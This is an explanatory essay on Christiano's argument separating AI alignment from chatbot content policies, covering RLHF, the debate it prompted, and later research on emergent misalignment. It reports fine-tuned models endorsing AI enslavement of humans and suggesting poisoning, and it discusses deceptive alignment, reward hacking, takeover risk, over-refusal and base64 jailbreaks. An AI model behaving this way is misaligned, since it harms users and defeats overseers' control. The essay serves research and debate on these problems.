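# Paul Christiano's "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications"

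## What Christiano argued in December 2022, and what prompted it

"AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications" is a short essay that the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted on 13 December 2022 to the blog ai-alignment.com and the forum LessWrong. Christiano uses "AI alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He argues that this problem is separate from how companies apply its solutions, such as training a chatbot to avoid sex, politics and insults. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the essay, and Christiano worried that people who disliked such restrictions would come to dislike alignment research as a whole, including the part meant to stop AI from killing everyone.

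At the time, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded to work on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. He had finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually led the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The American standards agency NIST, which later hired him, credits him with pioneering work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the company used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. This work gave him first-hand knowledge of RLHF and a stake in its reputation.

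### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, is first trained only to continue text the way a web page might. This doesn't teach it to answer questions well, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same difficulty with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a function that predicted the choices and trained the robot to score highly on it. About an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

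In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT the same way, with small changes in how it collected the data.

The work starts with supervised fine-tuning. Some 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and every ranking yielded a set of pairs with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score $r$. The fit rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

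$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If answers A and B score the same, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

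Last comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm nudges the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. What the algorithm maximises, leaving out a refinement, is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same probability for the earlier model, which was trained only to imitate examples. The second term penalizes the chatbot for drifting from that model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a chatbot trained too hard against a reward model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

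To see what people can and cannot change here, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a bookshop in a village of 300 people. Answer A is "No, you would probably lose the money." Answer B is "What a lovely idea! There are many factors to weigh." The company has told its raters to reward candour, and 80 out of 100 pick A. A's fitted score is then $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, higher than B's. Assume these are the only two answers, the starting model gives them equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of A by $e^{1.39/0.5}$, or about 16, so the chatbot gives A 94% of the time.

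Now the company rewrites its guidelines and tells raters to mark down anything that might discourage a customer. This time 20 out of 100 pick A, the difference in scores becomes −1.39, and the blunt answer's share drops to 6%. The training code is the same, and the alignment technique worked both times, so anyone annoyed by the second chatbot is objecting to the guidelines.

The InstructGPT project had real examples of this. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to their own preferences, since they wrote the contractors' instructions. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The model trained under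 the helpfulness rule was too willing to comply with harmful requests. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

But policy and technique were harder to separate in practice than in the bookshop case. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, though nobody had wanted hedging on a question like this. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and that its answers were long-winded partly because trainers preferred longer ones. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the company intended it or whether training made the model more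 cautious than intended. An unintended refusal is a failure of alignment in Christiano's sense, and better alignment research would help to remove it.

### The week of the post

In a post the same week, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that every company that released a chatbot tried to make it incapable of saying anything offensive, and that journalists then tricked it into saying it loved racism and ran headlines about it. OpenAI, he wrote, had worked harder to prevent this than anyone before it and had still failed. Users found that ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if they put the request in base 64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits.

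Alexander doubted that more of the same training would close such gaps. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence, and had needed some 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. Alexander also objected that the goals of the training conflicted with each other. He guessed that OpenAI asked its raters for answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, which is close to the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" of the InstructGPT instructions. When ChatGPT didn't know something, it made up an answer to sound helpful. When Alexander asked it about the average heights of men and women, it avoided stating the truth, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. He argued that punishing unhelpful answers leads to more false ones, and that punishing false answers leads to more offensive ones.

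Alexander also worried that a sufficiently clever future AI could behave well while people were watching and do as it liked afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. He thought ChatGPT was far too stupid for that. He concluded that, whatever one thinks about racist chatbots, it is probably bad that the leading AI companies cannot control their AIs, and that the people who want less racist AI and the people who fear being killed by AI should join forces.

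Christiano and Alexander both treat an offensive answer that the company tried to prevent as evidence of poor control, but they draw different lessons about tactics. Alexander thinks this gives the two camps a common cause. Christiano worries that if the public knows alignment mainly as the thing that makes chatbots prim, everyone who hates prim chatbots will have a reason to oppose it.

### The argument

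The essay opens with the definition of alignment, which Christiano had given more fully in April 2018. "Clarifying AI alignment" defines an AI as aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its competence. An assistant who buys you apples because it believes you like them is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. The definition also leaves out what it would be right to want. Christiano said in 2018 that it was much narrower than some other definitions, and that both "trying" and "what H wants" still needed clarifying.

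Christiano's definition of alignment referred to an AI's "operator" in 2018 and its "designer" in 2022. The difference matters little for a human assistant or a research model in a laboratory, but with ChatGPT the designer is OpenAI and the person typing is a customer. A chatbot that refuses a customer's request because OpenAI wants it to refuse is aligned under the 2022 wording. Under the 2018 wording, the same refusal looks like misalignment if the customer is the operator. Ouyang and colleagues wrote about aligning models with the intent of users. Christiano doesn't discuss the change in the essay, though it bears directly on the people whose anger he was worried about.

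Christiano then says he works on alignment because he thinks that without it, AI systems are reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He puts the total risk at around 10–20%. He doesn't argue for this figure, and when a reader asked him to, he pointed to longer treatments by other people. In the interview with Filan a year earlier, he had given the same range for the share of humanity's potential that he expected to be lost through failures of alignment, which is a slightly different quantity. That estimate already allowed for the chance that things go well; he thought the loss would be close to total if alignment failed completely.

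Christiano also explained the thinking behind the number in the interview. He imagined a world that has handed nearly all its mental work to machines, including running most armies, as if every person had ten bad employees. People would find it hard to take the work back, because nothing else could do it as efficiently and because the machines could stop them. In his default scenario, people slowly came to understand less and less of what was going on, like a rich man whose instructions somehow never lead to anything.

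The essay's distinction between alignment and its near-term applications does not depend on the 10–20% risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can still accept that a chatbot's politeness is no evidence about it. The essay's urgency does depend on the estimate, because a backlash against alignment research would do little harm if the research averts little risk.

Christiano considers existing AI systems already misaligned, though far too weak to take over the world. ChatGPT makes up facts and often defends them when challenged. AI systems also say offensive things or help people break the law when the company that built them would rather they did not. Offensiveness counts as misalignment here only because it goes against the designer's wishes, so a chatbot that is offensive by design would still be aligned.

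By the strict definition, these examples prove a little less than Christiano says. They show systems *doing* what their designers didn't want, whereas the definition is about what a system is *trying* to do. An invented fact might be an honest mistake, like the apples. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, they measured truthfulness rather than honesty, because to measure honesty they would have had to compare the model's statements with its beliefs, which they couldn't read. But ignorance doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's inventions, given how OpenAI trained it. The company said that reinforcement learning gave the model no source of truth. It pushed the model towards answers that raters would like, and raters can like a confident invention.

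Because present systems fail in these ways, researchers can test alignment techniques on them and learn what works before the stakes rise. Christiano most wanted to work on honesty, which he expected to become harder and more important as AI systems become able to make claims that people cannot check. In RLHF today, a rater can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist. But once raters cannot tell true answers from merely persuasive ones, a reward model fitted to their choices cannot distinguish them either.

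Companies were using alignment techniques to train very conservative and inoffensive systems, and Christiano worried about a backlash. If the companies or others presented these systems as alignment's great successes, frustrated users might take "alignment" to mean making AI inoffensive. He said that he didn't envy anyone who had to decide how a chatbot should behave, and that such decisions draw unusual scrutiny because anyone can run the model many times and see what it does. He didn't accuse any company of making a mistake, but he asked the public to keep its opinion of those decisions separate from its opinion of alignment.

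Christiano argued that success at alignment would let developers decide whether their systems write erotica or comment on current politics. Different developers could decide differently, customers could pick the AI they liked, and legislators could set limits. He had personal opinions on these questions but did not think it was an alignment researcher's job to push for them. He thought nearly everyone should prefer a world in which people choose how AI systems behave to one in which their behavior depends on accidents of training. This is the most persuasive part of the essay and requires the least agreement about catastrophe, though it assumes that customers have developers to choose between.

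Christiano did take a side on one decision, writing that developers should not build and deploy systems that carry a significant risk of killing everyone. He promised to argue for this in public, help build a consensus behind it and, if necessary, help governments step in. He thought the main danger of people equating alignment with corporate policy was that they might resist these efforts too.

The essay's text doesn't mention RLHF, the method behind the chatbots in question. Its argument would apply to any technique that lets a developer steer a model. It also leaves open whether developing RLHF was a good idea, which Christiano discussed in a separate post in January 2023.

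The essay gives no test for a "significant risk of killing everyone" either. A reader asked in the comments how Christiano would judge GPT-4, the successor to the models behind the first ChatGPT. Christiano answered that he would first test whether the model could take over if it tried, as ARC was starting to do, and then consider whether anything in its training might lead it to try. If both were plausible, he would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to explain what experiments made it confident that the model wouldn't attempt a takeover, and how well those experiments would have detected the problem.

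Christiano thought GPT-4 passed because it wasn't capable enough. If a model were capable enough, he would next look for sudden jumps to new kinds of reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its trainers intended. Another reader asked what "take over" could mean for a program that only produces text. Christiano replied that the danger was greatest when people deployed such a program as an agent, with its text going straight to a computer as commands and its outputs chosen to bring about some result. He wrote that a few years earlier one could have said nobody used these models that way, but that it had already become common with GPT-4.

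## Objections to separating alignment from its uses

Most people who answered Christiano's essay accepted that prim chatbots might turn the public against alignment, but they objected to his remedy of keeping alignment and its uses apart. The most direct reply was *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. Casper called his own post "a reply but not an objection" and accepted Christiano's warning, but he rejected the idea that work on preventing human extinction has little to do with the problems AI causes now.

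### Casper's reply and the self-driving car

Casper began with present harms, writing that people who care about health or animal welfare should, for the same reasons, care whether recommender systems, self-driving cars and AI weapons go well. He also expected the lessons to carry over. Safe cars need ways to detect and handle anomalies, and a good recommender system has to work out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. Laws on discriminatory AI would define harm and establish methods of recourse, and Casper hoped the same bureaucracy would later make it harder to release a dangerous system. Finally, he argued that the field needs allies, much as Scott Alexander had.

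Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought some present-day uses of alignment might deserve to be an altruist's top priority, and that people with ordinary uses for AI were worth helping and learning from. But he wanted others to judge his research by its actual aim. Hardly any of it concerned the subtleties of human values, and he expected regulation against catastrophe to look extremely different from regulation of autonomous weapons or discrimination. If ARC blurred these differences, some people would judge its work by the wrong standard, and others would like it for reasons he considered "kind of dishonest".

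His example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a network for signs that it has produced an output in an unusual way. Casper, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was surprised to hear that such a tool might not help with self-driving cars. Christiano replied that ARC had two particular failures in mind. In the first, an AI might think about the world very differently from people, and answer questions by working out what a human would say instead of what is true. That becomes dangerous when the AI can fool people permanently. A car is unlikely to have this problem, because engineers can find out what was really on the road and train on it. In the second, an AI understands that it is being tested and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act, which may have nothing to do with car crashes. Christiano wrote that anyone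 who took ARC's theoretical work for an attempt to fix cars should ask why ARC wasn't just investigating which failures matter most for cars.

Casper disagreed, answering that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that would find the insidious cases but miss the ordinary ones. Another commenter suggested a truth probe, which compares a network's internal activity on a statement and on its negation to find out which of the two the network represents as true. The commenter argued that the probe would find nothing in a car that drives badly, because such a car usually isn't concealing that it could drive well. Casper pointed out that the same kind of comparison could work for other concepts. The commenter replied that research improving such comparisons in general would help with cars, while research adding constraints specific to truth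 would help less. Casper accepted the distinction and thought they had probably found the crux of their disagreement.

By then Christiano and Casper disagreed less than their titles suggest. They had also used "near-term applications" differently, Christiano for uses of alignment techniques in current products and Casper for any hard problem involving AI and society, including unemployment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where his post also appeared, Casper explained that he had used "separate" to mean "disjoint" and pictured two fields with a healthy overlap. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, strongly agreed with Christiano's essay but found its title misleading. He had taken the title to mean that alignment is distinct from near-term alignment concerns, and he proposed "AI Alignment is distinct from how it is used in the near-term". Nanda's title fits the essay better,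 since Christiano counts ChatGPT's invented facts as a current alignment problem.

They still disagreed about what causes hostility to alignment. Casper thought it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that the safety community's neglect of near-term work was a much bigger cause than inoffensive chatbots. That is strong wording for his evidence, a number of recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt that the community dismissed them. One deep learning researcher on the forum supported him, describing the community as somewhat cliquey and dismissive.

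Another commenter there gave the opposite advice. If the people you most want to influence are the technophiles building AI, and they regard most near-term campaigners as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", then you should visibly distance yourself from those campaigners and put less effort into good relations with them. Someone else objected that researchers tend to see such positioning as vaguely dishonest, and that it is better to agree or disagree with work according to whether you find it sound. But the two audiences do want different things, so a safety researcher who wins over AI ethics campaigners by supporting more rules for chatbots may well irritate the users Christiano was worried about.

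### Whose wishes an aligned AI serves

Commenters under Christiano's essay argued at length about who gains if alignment succeeds. One LessWrong commenter wrote that if most customers could choose whichever AI they liked, as Christiano pictured, there would presumably be no backlash. Serious anger seemed likely only if economies of scale left a few large corporations building every competitive AI, and all of them were too cautious for many users. But in that world, the commenter argued, people would be right to fear concentrated power, and it would not be unreasonable to direct some of that fear at alignment itself, because alignment in Christiano's sense puts a system's abilities at its designer's disposal. The commenter asked why people shouldn't work instead on AI that tries to satisfy humanity's overall values, and added that on some ethical views concentrated power could be worse than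 extinction. The commenter didn't endorse the backlash but expected to feel conflicted about it.

Christiano doubted that letting people choose between AIs with different restrictions would prevent anger. Similarly, someone who finds most houses ugly inside is unhappy about it even after finding one they like, because they had to search for it and still spend time in other people's houses. He granted that the backlash would be bigger if every AI had the same restrictions.

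Christiano also thought the number of developers didn't matter. Getting things done has historically taken a lot of human labour, and if AI makes that labour much less valuable, the owners of capital may take all the profit and a state may be able to oppress its people without much help from them. This could happen with three developers or with a hundred. Christiano expected only a small number of massive training runs, but he thought developers would compete on price, which would keep their profit margins reasonable and leave them no more powerful than the companies that sell computing power or build products on top of the models. He thought it implausible that anyone could build AI able to pursue humanity's overall values but not those of a smaller group. If he is right, turning away from alignment in the narrow sense doesn't lead to a safer version of it.

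The commenter pressed him on cartels, arguing that companies could collude by indoctrinating their AIs with the same ideology rather than by fixing prices. Governments don't forbid this and may even encourage it. The companies' cultural power would be like that of universities, the press and social media today, but far more concentrated. The commenter also suggested that a small group's values may not be well defined, because moral progress might need a large and diverse population whose members have roughly equal power. If so, a method for working out what people would want after long reflection might not help a small group.

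Christiano answered that price cartels are illegal and that high prices draw in new competitors. He thought ideological collusion would also be illegal if it served the companies' preferences rather than their customers', or would at least make the companies a political target. This is his weakest reply, because he cited no law and competition law deals mainly with prices and markets. Companies can also adopt the same cautious policies without any agreement, because they fear the same bad press. He thought it more likely that the dominant side in some wider political conflict would impose its views on AI, and he conceded that the losing side might then resent near-term applications of alignment. But he wrote that they would do better to oppose building AI than to hope it stays uncontrollable.

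An AI that nobody controls probably wouldn't protect the losing side, so the advice seems sound, but it works less well if alignment research itself speeds up the development that side opposes. Christiano saw this too. The version of the objection he could most understand came from people who dislike AI's effects and so resist all research that makes it more appealing to build, including safety research. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) likewise defines alignment by what the developer intended, but still describes four problems that might make alignment efforts increase large-scale risk.

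Later writers have made the worry about power more specific. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes people inside an AI company using its technology to seize control, and systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve society but work for one person or a small group. Christiano's definition doesn't handle secret loyalties well because it treats the designer as having a single will. If an engineer secretly makes a model loyal to himself, the model is aligned with the engineer but misaligned with the company. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that people must address the distribution of AI's power as they build and deploy the technology, because centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future. Christiano preferred to leave that distribution to institutions that ordinary people can understand, and he distrusted schemes that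 shift power to whoever makes the detailed technical decisions.

Another reader objected that AI developers don't share the reader's values, so an AI aligned with them definitely won't do what the reader wants, whereas an unaligned one might. Christiano replied that people with different values build products you like all the time, and that you can choose among them. That is a reasonable answer for customers, but it doesn't help a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI, because the applicant never chose the product. The objection is also incomplete, because an AI outside its developers' control would have no particular reason to share the reader's values either.

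### Whether developers can change one rule at a time

Christiano assumed that developers who had solved alignment could decide whether a system writes erotica or discusses politics. An accidental finding in early 2025 suggested that, with present methods, such decisions can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained an unlabeled security flaw. The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who'd had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of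 questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team called this emergent misalignment.

Flawed code alone didn't produce the effect. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The assistant's apparent intentions in the training data seem to have mattered more than the code itself.

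At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

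To find out why, the researchers split the model's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One feature, active in all the misaligned models they examined, corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. So a model that learns to give bad advice about cars may be learning to play a character who gives bad advice about everything. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task by itself, but that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more stable and efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving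 better elsewhere.

No company's content policy requires sabotaged code or bad medical advice, so these results are only indirectly relevant to Christiano's examples. A closer case is the "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of bad responses in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. This supports Christiano, since a developer can evidently remove refusals without making a model malicious in general. But removing all refusals also removes protection that nearly every customer would want.

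Swearing is even closer to the kind of choice Christiano had in mind. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an informal study, fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers rewritten to include swear words but keep the same facts. The model became generally less polite, more selfish and less coherent. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed policies such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. A developer who wanted only the swearing would also have changed the model's politics. The author read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and found 10 clearly malicious. Many of the others had scored badly for their language, although the judge had been told to ignore it. The study used one small model and relied mainly on one reader, so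 it can't show how common such side effects are.

None of this refutes the distinction between alignment and its applications. A rule about swearing that changes a model's politics is a failure of alignment by Christiano's definition, and a good example of the training accidents he wanted to eliminate. But a company can't yet treat its content rules as independent settings, because relaxing one at a user's request requires a change in training that may affect the model's other behavior.

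The size of those effects is uncertain, partly because harmless data can produce them too. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* produced them by training on unpopular tastes and traced them to the tastes' unpopularity. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 such examples, and separately a set of harmless toilet-themed preferences, to argue that training data can cause emergent misalignment merely by being unusual. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests.

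Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test to deal with some of these problems. It covers eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. For each kind they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

$\Delta$ is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened. If a model deceives 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and averaged the results. Ministral-3-14B worsened most, at 0.565, though part of that may reflect a loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, at 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method didn't reach much of its unusual architecture. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned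 answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but discrimination rose by 0.18. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the exact ranking may not hold, but the spread suggests that side effects depend heavily on the model.

Side effects can also be narrow, which makes them easy to miss. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which selecting by sex is appropriate, as in animal breeding. The training raised the rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, but barely changed the models' scores on general alignment tests. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. Adding examples of good answers from the affected domain did, but a developer can only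 do this if they know which domain the training has damaged.

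## The January 2023 defence of RLHF research, and how it has held up

A month after the essay, Christiano published a longer post about whether his work on RLHF had done more good than harm. It answered people inside AI safety, some of whom thought RLHF had mainly made chatbots easier to sell, whereas the December essay was written for people who might blame alignment research for prim chatbots. Christiano still stood behind his work from 2017 to 2020, but he rejected a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wrote that research on the method needs an argument that it helps with some important failure. The December essay had already distinguished alignment from the rules companies use it to impose, and the January post also distinguished it from RLHF.

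### The case for building the basic method first

Since 2015 Christiano had thought that training an AI on people's judgments of its actions was the simplest plausible way to align it. He expected problems with this approach because the consequences of an action are hard to judge, and because a deceptively aligned AI might turn on people too quickly for them to stop it. He wanted to work on these problems, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to weren't interested in them because they thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. He worked on RLHF partly to answer that objection. At first he considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

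Christiano argued that most fields advance by solving real problems one at a time. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF would fail in some exotic way if nobody has built it and models still fail in mundane ways. Building it also shows which problems are real. He wrote that much of the older work on alignment is necessary only if RLHF needs an impractical amount of human feedback.

He also expected later methods to reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate other AIs. Both methods learn a reward from expensive judgments, as RLHF does. Finally, he valued the practical experience that RLHF provides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought some of those plans were not much more complex than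 RLHF with AI helping the raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

The methods meant to follow RLHF took longer to start working than Christiano had planned. In the comments, he admitted that he had expected debate, and methods that split a hard question into easier ones, to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. This weakens his defence, because much of the value of doing RLHF early came from reaching the next step sooner. If that step needed much larger models, he could have left RLHF to others and worked on something better suited to small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

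### Hidden problems, imitation and impracticality

Some critics said that RLHF covers up problems by training away behavior that looks bad and leaving behavior that looks fine but isn't. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to produce and study. He expected that without it, developers would patch the same faults with cruder tricks, and he saw little reason to think that superficial problems lead anyone to deep solutions.

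Others considered RLHF less safe than imitation. One commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the world the text describes, while RLHF distorts the model's picture of the world in unintended ways. The commenter cited a post on mode collapse, the tendency of some tuned models to give less varied answers. Another reader pointed out that the post had studied text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained by supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Christiano couldn't see what safety property a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of web text, and called the idea "kind of magical thinking". Later research supports him, because it found that training a model to imitate insecure code can make it behave maliciously, even without reinforcement learning. He did accept that RLHF has one danger of its own, that a model trained for high ratings will probably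 try to get them by any means, including driving the raters insane.

The most sweeping objection was that the approach can't work at all, so a first step along it is worthless and may mislead people about the field's progress. Christiano agreed that this argument would be powerful if its premise were true. He thought its supporters hadn't shown that the difficulties arrive soon after AI reaches human level, or that RLHF can't be fundamentally improved. He considered it an open empirical question whether deceptive alignment would appear despite simple countermeasures. The existing arguments made it plausible, he wrote, but weren't strong enough to raise anyone's confidence from 50% to 90%.

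### The dispute with Habryka over ChatGPT

Christiano argued at greatest length against the objection that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous AI closer. He replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, and that by the time it was, someone else would have developed it. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He also expected any delay to be partly wasted. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly, and that most useful safety work would happen once systems were close to being dangerous.

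Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. Christiano found $10 billion totally unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion including large companies' internal spending. The increase was then 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was probably happy to agree.

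Christiano had also complained that if every famous event in AI had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. For independent causes it is the squares of the effects that add up. If investment typically strays $100 billion from its expected level, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion:

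$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

They then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring human-level AI. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring it one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that its release brought human-level AI 1–4 weeks closer. Habryka gave the new money three to five times the weight because he thought it would be spent more directly on human-level AI than most AI investment is. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and his overall estimate was 8–16 weeks.

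These numbers are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. If Habryka is right that it accounts for at least half, its share was at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on good conversations, in which case RLHF was responsible for very little. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that without RLHF OpenAI would have struggled to stop the model from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

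Christiano's evidence came from side-by-side comparisons he had seen of two OpenAI models. In these, text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning. Habryka's evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which turned hostile to users. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly even by the standards of supervised fine-tuning. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 didn't do.

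Neither comparison settles the question. Sydney could also search the web, and users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. The two davinci models had mostly faced tame tests, which reveal little about what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on its bad answers. If so, RLHF's commercial value came mostly from keeping chatbots inoffensive, the near-term application that Christiano wanted the public to distinguish from alignment.

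Much later, Christiano added a footnote estimating how much he had personally accelerated AI. He "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in 2017–2020, but not among the top ten. He put his contribution at a few tenths of a percent of progress in that period, or perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought the stronger case against him was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, which is a broader issue than RLHF.

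### Nielsen's criticism

Christiano wrote the footnote partly in response to Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racial slurs in 2016, AI would still be a minor story on page 19 of the *New York Times*. He admired the January post's integrity but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen was still torn, because practical work is also where researchers learn fastest.

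Nielsen was less torn by 2025, when he made a broader argument in *ASI existential risk*. He argued that the main danger of superintelligence is the destructive power it would give its users, whether or not people stay in control of it. He therefore considered control a subsidiary goal, and thought that pursuing it single-mindedly can do harm. His main example, in a postscript, was RLHF, because the techniques that make consumer chatbots polite also help militaries and criminals build systems that serve their purposes. Christiano's December essay had welcomed the prospect of different developers choosing different behavior for their AIs, but Nielsen fears what some of them will choose.

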